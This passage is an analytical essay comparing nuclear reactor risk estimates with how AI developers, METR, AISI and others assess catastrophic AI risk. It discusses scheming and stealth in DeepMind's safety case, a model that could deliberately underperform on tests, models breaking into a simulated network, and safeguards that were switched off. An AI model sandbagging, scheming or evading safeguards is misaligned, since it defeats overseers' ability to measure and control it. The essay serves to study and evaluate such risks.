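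The study also missed events. When the Oak Ridge team rechecked a tenth of the reports, it found four more potential precursors, and it estimated from this that it had caught 83 per cent of all potential precursors. The team had also given a low rating to an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that resembled Three Mile Island, because the plant's report contained too little information. The Lewis Committee had hoped that early stages of unknown accidents would show up in operating plants. The Davis-Besse incident was an example, but analysts could not recognise it from the report even after they knew what had happened at Three Mile Island.

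In March 1978, an electrical fault at Rancho Seco knocked out instruments, and the reactor cooled too quickly. Minogue wrote that this was arguably a new class of accident that no risk assessment had covered. The Lewis Committee, which worried that "something will turn up", reported six months after the fault that it saw no clear sign of a new class of accident.

Minarick and Kukielka worked for Science Applications, the firm that had analysed WASH-1400 for EPRI. So did Basin and colleagues, who wrote the "independent" review of their study. The reviewers considered the ranking of events reasonable but the total only an indicator, and wrote that comparing it with a PRA result "has no meaning of itself".

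The NRC still compared the contractors' estimate with those in the published PRAs. After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range to 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 3.5 × 10⁻³, while the published PRAs averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Minogue called the two "not inconsistent" once Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out, on the assumption that repairs had prevented a repeat. The other 49 events give about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is closer to the PRA average. But leaving out the three worst events would improve any safety record, and repairs prevent only the accidents that people already know about. A provisional estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which suggests a real improvement, though only eight events from those years had probabilities above one in 1,000.

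### Counting core melts

The simplest check is to divide the number of accidents by the years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by the early 2010s. The number of accidents depends on what people count, but almost every list includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors.

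| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site with a well-known severe accident | 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 5,000) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Each reactor in those accidents | 5 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 3,000) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A broader list of core damage | 8 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 1,900) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The lower end of each interval is the rate that would give a 5 per cent chance of at least as many accidents as were observed. The upper end is the rate that would give a 5 per cent chance of that many or fewer. The calculation assumes that accidents are independent and the rate is constant. The interval in the second row is too narrow because the three Fukushima accidents were not independent: one tsunami struck all three reactors.

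Published estimates are similar. Rose and Sweeting calculated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, or about four in 15,000. With some 440 reactors operating, that rate averages 1.2 core melts per decade. The physicist M.V. Ramana, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, counts five commercial reactors with core damage. He contrasts this record with the makers' claims for two newer designs, which are one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for Areva's EPR and one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000.

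People disagree about which events to count because "core damage" can mean anything from a few melted fuel rods to the destruction of a reactor. Lévêque defines a major accident as a core melt that reaches at least level 5 on the seven-level international scale. This definition includes Three Mile Island but excludes many smaller accidents. A strict definition suits an estimate of harm to the public, but WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150 calculated how often a core melts or is damaged, however much radioactivity escapes.

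They also disagree about which years to count. If reactors have become safer, including early accidents makes the present rate look too high. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that accidents causing more than $20 million of damage became much rarer after Chernobyl and have stayed about as rare since. Rose and Sweeting found that learning from experience had little or no effect on the accident rate, depending on the database. Both can be right, because core melts are much rarer than costly accidents, and a handful of melts can show only a very large trend.

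Deciding which reactors to count is harder. No American power plant has used Chernobyl's design, and few face a tsunami like the one at Fukushima. American plants alone have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. That gives the same rate as the three sites worldwide, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, but with a much wider interval, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁴. Each exclusion makes the remaining reactors more alike but leaves less evidence about them, and a group narrowed to a single plant will almost certainly have had no accidents.

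The NRC responded to the accident counts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of frequently asked questions. NRC commissioner George Apostolakis, whose earlier statistical work had been a model for the Oak Ridge calculation, started the project in 2013. Critics had complained that PRAs gave much lower accident frequencies than the historical record and that none had predicted the Fukushima accident. Apostolakis was concerned that the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of PRA models.

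He had a point about both, since a worldwide average is a poor estimate for one plant, and a PRA groups accidents into classes instead of predicting each one in detail. But in 1978 the Lewis Committee had named tsunamis as a cause to deal with, and NUREG-1150 left out accidents that affect several reactors at once. At Fukushima, a tsunami caused accidents at several reactors. Analysts had the tools to represent such an accident, so its absence from the main studies is a stronger criticism than a failure to predict the details would be.

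### The NRC's later studies

The NRC published its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) in November 2012. SOARCA used newer computer models to follow selected accidents at Peach Bottom and Surry, and accounted for safety and security equipment added since the earlier studies. It updated the estimates of how much radioactivity escapes and whom it harms. Because it did not add up all the ways a core can be damaged, it offers no new total to compare with those of 1975 and 1990.

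In September 2011, six months after Fukushima, the NRC's commissioners ordered a broader study, a "Level 3" PRA, which follows accidents from the first fault to the harm outside the plant. The NRC says that only such a study can estimate the health risks in its safety goals. The site it chose has two Westinghouse pressurised-water reactors. Its analysts set out to cover accidents during shutdown, stored spent fuel, and accidents at both reactors together, all of which NUREG-1150 had left out. The Union of Concerned Scientists had particularly criticised the omission of spent fuel, and also objected that the NRC set no minimum standards for the risk calculations that plant owners perform.

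In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that earthquakes account for more than half of the frequency of accidents that damage both cores while the reactors are running. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reactor has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. If the two were independent, the probability of both suffering core damage in the same year would be 10⁻⁸. But if an earthquake strong enough to damage both cores strikes once in 100,000 years, the probability is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. Multiplying the probabilities for neighbouring reactors ignores shared causes, as does multiplying them for neighbouring control rods.

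Cooper and colleagues write that limits on time and resources reduced the analysis of whole-site risk to a proof of concept. The analysts studied one large earthquake that damages both reactors and the spent fuel pools. The eight combinations of releases they calculated have a total frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The NRC had warned readers of NUREG-1150 that, at frequencies this low, unstudied events could change the answer. The team simply added the harm from the pools to the harm from the reactors. The shutdown analysis covers only internal causes, so the study still omits earthquakes and fires during shutdown.

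The study also describes the plant as it was in 2012. It includes FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that the industry added after Fukushima, only as a side calculation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, says in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report* (Anderson, 2026) that FLEX has cut the core damage frequency by about half.

On 20 May 2026 the NRC issued a summary volume, the last draft report from its Level 3 probabilistic risk assessment project, having already released 21 others. *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) lists the reviewers as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an owners' group for pressurised-water reactors and an internal advisory group. All three have ties to the NRC or the industry. The public could also comment on the drafts, and comments on the summary closed on 20 July.

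Anderson wrote that the results support SOARCA and show very large margins to the safety goals, but argued against requiring such studies for existing plants unless the benefits justify the cost. The industry would then rely on results from one site to judge the safety of the rest, even though NUREG-1150 had found large differences between similar plants.

### How well can any of this test one in 100,000?

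It is much easier to disprove a low estimate from the accident record than to confirm one. If the world's reactors had an average core melt frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.15, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 2,000. That average is not credible for the world. The mean implied by WASH-1400, 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, fits the record much better, giving an expected 1.2 accidents and a 12 per cent chance of three or more. For American reactors alone, even 10⁻⁵ gives about a 5 per cent chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, so the record is evidence against that figure but does not rule it out.

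Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the accident frequency is no higher than 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world's 440 reactors would need almost 700 years to accumulate that many, so no single plant's operating record could be long enough.

Precursor incidents can be used to estimate lower frequencies of core damage than accidents can, because they are more common. If 100 reactors together have one incident every ten years, and each incident has a one in 100 chance of damaging a core, the frequency of core damage is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Analysts can check the number of incidents within a few decades. The one in 100 chance is still a judgement, and for the Browns Ferry fire two groups of specialists gave probabilities that differed by a factor of 100.

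Comparing rival teams' estimates can show how much an estimate depends on who makes it, but agreement between teams is weaker evidence that it is right. Five of the analyses in the Halden study used the same human-error handbook or a simplified version of it, so they could share its mistakes. Tests with simulator crews can expose some of those mistakes in tasks that people often fail, and official re-analyses can add causes that earlier studies left out, but neither lets analysts observe an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

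## How are estimates of catastrophic AI risk made and checked now?

WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150 estimated the frequency, per year of operation, with which a reactor core would melt or suffer damage. Developers of the most capable AI models usually publish no such frequency. They assess whether a model's capabilities cross a danger threshold, and they describe the remaining risk in words such as "low".

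Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model and a longer risk report that covers all its models. Its judgement on each kind of catastrophe has four parts:

- a threat model, which describes how AI could help cause the catastrophe;
- capability tests, which stand in for the harm because nobody can safely observe it;
- safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers;
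- a verdict on whether the model crosses a threshold and how much risk remains.

### Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to approved organisations. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. It had decided the same about the previous version, Mythos 5.1, whose system card explains the reasoning in detail.

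Anthropic defines two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, without using probabilities. A model crosses CB-1, the lower one, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing a new kind of weapon that could do such damage.

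Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 five automated tests. The first three concern CB-1 and the last two CB-2.

| Test | Result that Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading the checks of companies that make DNA | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | One pathogen of ten |
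| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of 57 human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Exceeded |

The model reached the notable level on four of the five tests. Anthropic has little confidence in the other test and plans to retire it, because its grading can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work.

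Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it assumed that the model did. It applied filters, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. It described the catastrophic risk with these measures in place as "low, but still not negligible".

The model also did well on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic relied on people's opinions of the model to decide that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, one of three chemists gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. Reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, planned too optimistically, and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

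By contrast, in another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best team without an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This result is close to what the CB-2 threshold describes, but five teams is a very small sample, and the plant specialists were not among the handful of world-leading experts the threshold refers to.

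The experts had also mostly used an earlier version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. If so, the exercise understated what the final model can do. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted results from similar team exercises with the November model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what number would have changed the verdict. He was not convinced that this method would detect a sudden jump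 in ability in advance.

Gradual changes may be harder to catch than a sudden jump, because Anthropic partly judges each model against the one before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the same weaknesses. Such comparisons are sensible for one release, but over ten releases, modest gains could add up to a model that crosses a threshold, even if no single comparison looks alarming.

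### What a frequency would require

Turning the verdict into a frequency would take several more numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year try to make such a weapon, a fifth of them turn to the model, a tenth of those get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. The model then adds

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.004 attacks a year,

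or one in 250 years. Without safeguards it would add one in 25 years. The capability tests bear mainly on the last factor, the gain in the chance of success.

Safeguards can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. The extra risk depends on who the contractors were, and they were a far smaller group than the public. But an analyst who assumed the filters were running everywhere would have made the same kind of mistake as one who trusted the cable rules at Browns Ferry.

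### An argument built from words

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The assessment is based on eight main claims, most of them graded in words. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training actually used, and tests of the finished models. Two of these use the grade "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely".

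Whether four moderate claims justify one strong claim depends on how independent they are. Suppose that "unlikely" means 15 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 per cent, and that each figure is the probability someone starting from even odds would reach from one line of evidence alone. If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they lower the probability to about 0.6 per cent. If they could all be wrong for the same reason, together they may be no stronger than the strongest one, and the probability stays at 15 per cent, about 26 times higher. WASH-1400 had the same problem when it multiplied the failure probabilities of neighbouring control rods.

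The seventh claim is that the "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the ways a catastrophe could happen. This claim raises the completeness problem that divided the Lewis Committee, and an AI developer has even less operating experience to draw on than the committee had. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer of its own safety.

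According to The Next Web, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. These ratings show that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew tenfold.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

The simplest outside check is to read the developer's case and decide whether the evidence supports it, as the AEC's staff did with the draft of WASH-1400. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic.

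The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models taking actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report it later published, and METR agreed with its assessment of the risk.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the full text. Anthropic sent a revised version during the review. METR assessed both versions and published an appendix explaining how its two reviews differed.

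METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public report. Like the Lewis Committee's verdict on WASH-1400, the finding is about how well a conclusion was supported. The conclusion may still be true, and the review does not offer a better estimate of the risk.

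Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 67 days later, on 20 October, and its review of the section on automated research after 83 days, on 5 November. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days after the second review. A reactor changes little in the two to three months these reviews took, but an AI developer can replace its models before a review of them is published.

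The two reviews also left out the report's section on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the whole report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should request one at least for the next report.

Reviewers of this kind depend on the developer for most of their facts, as Sandia and the NRC's staff depended on the owners' study at Indian Point.

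### Measuring one input

Outsiders can learn more by testing part of the estimate themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as the institute's hardest such test so far. The designers consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, gave the network stronger defences than an earlier one, and did not deliberately leave a way in.

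GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had reported the first success by any model on its small, weakly defended network only in April.

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. This is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 attempts were on the same one. WASH-1400 had a similar problem when it extended its results from two reactors to a hundred.

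The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. These results are strong evidence about one input, the chance that an unopposed attack succeeds. A full estimate would also need the number of attackers, how often safeguards and defenders each stop them, and the damage from each attack.

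A second outside evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results do not directly conflict, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no single meaning. They matter for OpenAI's own verdict because OpenAI defines its "Critical" level partly by whether a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

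Irregular's results on separate skills show why such tests are hard to turn into a risk estimate. The average success rate at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but Sol never broke into Zero Energy and Astra did so in every completed run. Small differences in the success rate per step become large over a long attack. A 20-step attack succeeds 4 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 85 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

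Irregular measured almost no improvement in avoiding detection, with 51 per cent for Sol and 52 per cent for Astra. Zero Energy had no defenders to avoid, so AISI's result does not show how much this weakness would matter in a real attack.

### A trial with people instead of a model alone

The risk depends on what people can do with a model, but most capability tests measure only the model's own performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, in which 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

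These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. A standard 90 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.3 to 2.3, so the trial is compatible with AI hindering novices or more than doubling their success. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks, which gave somewhat more information and suggested that AI raised success about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

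The trial is good evidence that a model can score highly on virology questions without being able to make a novice competent in the laboratory. But it used models from mid-2025, and the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2026 are much more capable. Such trials take months to run and analyse, so their results will usually apply to models that people have stopped using.

### When the measurement lands on the threshold

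METR also measures models before release, although it relies heavily on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and ran a few tests. Its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

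In November, METR (2026) described a later, separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which it had far more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. In judging this risk, Anthropic looks for two signs, which are a sustained doubling of the pace because of AI and a model that is close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed.

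The range matters more than the best estimate here. If 1.9 is the median of a log-normal distribution and 3 is its 95th percentile, the chance that the true speed-up is above the threshold of 2 is about 43 per cent. A verdict of "not crossed" doesn't show how close that is to an even chance. Outsiders had produced a useful number, but Anthropic still decided how to interpret it.

### Building the whole estimate again

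In the most demanding check, outsiders build their own case about the risk from scratch instead of judging the developer's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to this. It assesses the risks from several AI developers' internal use of AI, using information the companies provided. The companies had no right to approve the published report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

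Unlike NUREG-1150, METR's report assessed the industry as a whole, so it does not provide a second estimate to compare with a developer's verdict on a particular model. It also covers only internal use, which leaves out the main route to a biological weapon, an outsider misusing a released model. METR said the project was a pilot and was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it recommended regular third-party assessments across the industry.

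### Models that produce numbers

Some researchers have tried to calculate AI risk with methods from the nuclear industry. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which assessors work through a list of hazards, trace the paths from an AI system to harm, and place the likelihood and severity of each in bands. The procedure gives assessors a common way to record their assumptions, but the likelihoods still depend largely on judgement.

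SaferAI, a French non-profit, has gone further for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each of which splits a type of attack into steps. The inputs are the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from each success. Experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how these inputs would change as AI models scored higher on two cybersecurity benchmarks. A computer then repeatedly drew values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of results, much as NUREG-1150 did with its 200 samples for Surry.

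An invented example shows how wide such a range can be. Suppose 100 groups each attack five times a year, 2 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in losses. The central estimate of losses is then $10 million a year.

| Errors in the four inputs, each with an error factor of 3 | Error factor of the result | Range of yearly losses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | $1.1 million to $90 million |
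| All in the same direction | 81 | $120,000 to $810 million |

The second row would apply if the experts were too worried about AI, or not worried enough, on every question. NUREG-1150 linked some of its estimates of human error for this reason. Simulated experts could make the problem worse, because language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

Reactor analysts could take many of their inputs from decades of records of pump and valve failures. AI analysts have few comparable records, so more of their inputs are opinions. The inputs also change faster. An expert who estimated the chance of a successful attack in April 2026, when a model had only just beaten AISI's weakly defended network, would have had good reason to revise the estimate by December. A model with explicit inputs is still easier to check than a rating such as "low", because a critic can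 change one input and see how the total changes.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require them to hire an outside evaluator.

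The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their risks. It also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice commit to independent outside evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

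Anthropic follows one compliance framework for both the Californian Act and the European code. It engages outside evaluators under that framework, but ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. The outside work the code calls for is model testing, which supplies inputs to a risk estimate. Neither the code nor the Act requires anyone outside the company to redo the whole estimate.

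## Do AI risk estimates need to be derived again by outsiders?

Outsiders mostly check AI developers' risk estimates by reading them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see much more of what companies keep private, and think people are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". But these auditors would still start from the developer's claims. The case for having outsiders build the estimate themselves is that a developer's staff gain from a low answer and share assumptions none of them questions, and that a reader cannot see what they left out.

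### Interests and shared assumptions

A developer that finds its model has crossed a threshold has to add safeguards or hold back the release, so it has an interest in the answer. That is a good reason to check its estimate, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low. As one would expect of nuclear industry groups, EPRI thought WASH-1400 was twelve times too pessimistic, and INPO thought the Oak Ridge estimate was thirty times too high. But the owners of Indian Point paid for a study whose mean for one reactor was about six times the WASH-1400 mean.

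Having outsiders redo an estimate could replace a bias towards low numbers with a bias towards high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting or join the AI safety field, which would push those groups' estimates up. In 1974 the critics of WASH-1400 put the risk at more than 400 times the draft's figure.

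Shared assumptions are harder to deal with, because a second team may hold them too. NUREG-1150's analysts built new models of the reactors but still left out sabotage, as the WASH-1400 team had. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A second team that used the usual method would make the same mistake. They also consider it circular to use language models in place of human experts, since the models then help to judge the risk from systems like themselves. Two teams that both did this might agree for that reason alone.

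### What a reader can and cannot find

Six reviewers tested the third claim, about omissions, in practice by reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, the company argued that an AI with aims of its own could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, with little help from the company.

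Software failures have caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million. In both cases, one change to an important system got past the ordinary controls. An AI with similar access might do as much damage without hiding anything.

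A careful reader can find some of what is missing. But the reviewers did this by making their own list of ways the model could cause harm, which is the first step in deriving an estimate again. They could not find out whether DeepMind had a fuller hazard analysis, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear to them whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

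Better access lets reviewers answer questions like these, but it does not make the argument sound. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but its reasoning was weak in several places.

Reviewers who only read a risk estimate can rarely tell how much risk it leaves out. The AEC's staff asked about cable-room fires in 1974, but it took a new analysis, including a walk through the plant, to estimate that fires would damage Peach Bottom's core more than four times as often as all internal causes combined. This is the best argument for having outsiders derive an estimate again, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

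### Nuclear mistakes with a counterpart in AI

WASH-1400 averaged a sensible upper bound with an absurdly low lower one. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, invites the same error. It puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent and argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean, about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean is 1.4 per cent. Bates may be right that the risk is more likely than not to be small, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the arithmetic mean.

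DeepMind also extends results from one system to others. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, if a Gemini model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests is also below the danger level. The alert threshold is meant to leave enough margin for this. But reactors of one type differ through incidental details of design, whereas an AI developer tries to make each model more capable than the last, and some of the skills a model needs for deception also make it a better product.

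A single cause can defeat several AI safeguards, just as one fire can disable several cooling systems. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent would then understate the chance that they all fail, as it does with neighbouring control rods. Checking for such links soon takes a lot of work, because five inputs make 10 pairs and ten make 45. In an extreme case, a model that deliberately does badly on tests would spoil every capability test at once. The DeepMind reviewers noted that the company had not ruled this out.

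The WASH-1400 summary was more confident than the analysis behind it, and Lewis and colleagues called its tone "generally soothing". The DeepMind reviewers found a similar gap. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not match the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim DeepMind needed, that Gemini could not match it in real use. DeepMind had also labelled the evidence for one premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with no worked example.

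People found most of these faults by reading, as the Lewis Committee had found the problem with WASH-1400's square-root method. The faults are good reasons to publish more and to pay for serious review, but they do not by themselves show that anyone has to derive the estimate again.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

An analyst can list a reactor's pumps and valves, and those parts will do the same job next year. Jackson and colleagues write that classical risk assessment assumes people can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. That assumption suits reactors much better than language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. SaferAI partly avoided this problem by drawing trees for cyberattacks instead of for the model. The steps of an attack change more slowly than AI models do, but a fixed tree still leaves out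 how attackers and defenders react to each other.

AI analysts have less data than nuclear analysts had, but the WASH-1400 team was also short of data and had to borrow failure rates from oil refineries. AI analysts have the added difficulty that they need to know how often attackers succeed without AI to work out how much it adds to the danger. As more attackers use AI, there will be fewer unassisted attacks to measure.

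The largest difference is that much of the harm feared from AI is deliberate. The WASH-1400 team left out sabotage because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues called the omission "deliberate, and proper". Leaving it out was tolerable because the accident calculation still gave some idea of how bad sabotage could be, though not of how often it would happen. The study cited analyses in which the worst sabotage did no more harm than the worst accident, and the thick pipes and backup cooling that protect against accidents also hinder saboteurs.

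Nothing similar limits the harm from a biological weapon. Analysts who followed the committee's rule strictly would have to leave out the main way AI could contribute to such an attack. Attackers also look for weak points, which makes averages misleading. Suppose there are ten ways round a filter, and nine work 0.1 per cent of the time while the tenth works 50 per cent of the time. The average success rate is about 5 per cent, but an attacker who has found the tenth way succeeds half the time.

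But the committee's reason applies mainly to one part of the calculation, the number of people who will try. Researchers can test how much a model helps someone who does try. In the earlier invented example, in which ten groups a year want a weapon, the model adds 0.04 per cent to each group's chance of success. An analyst could publish that figure and leave the number of groups to intelligence agencies. The committee also saw some use for the method in dealing with deliberate harm. It suggested using the method to help choose reactor sites and designs in countries where conventional war was a real possibility.

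### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a number for the total risk means anything. They object to using the probability that AI causes human extinction to inform public policy. A forecaster can defend a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record. For asteroid strikes, thousands of small impacts and some physics allow a reasonable estimate of the rare large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no comparable basis.

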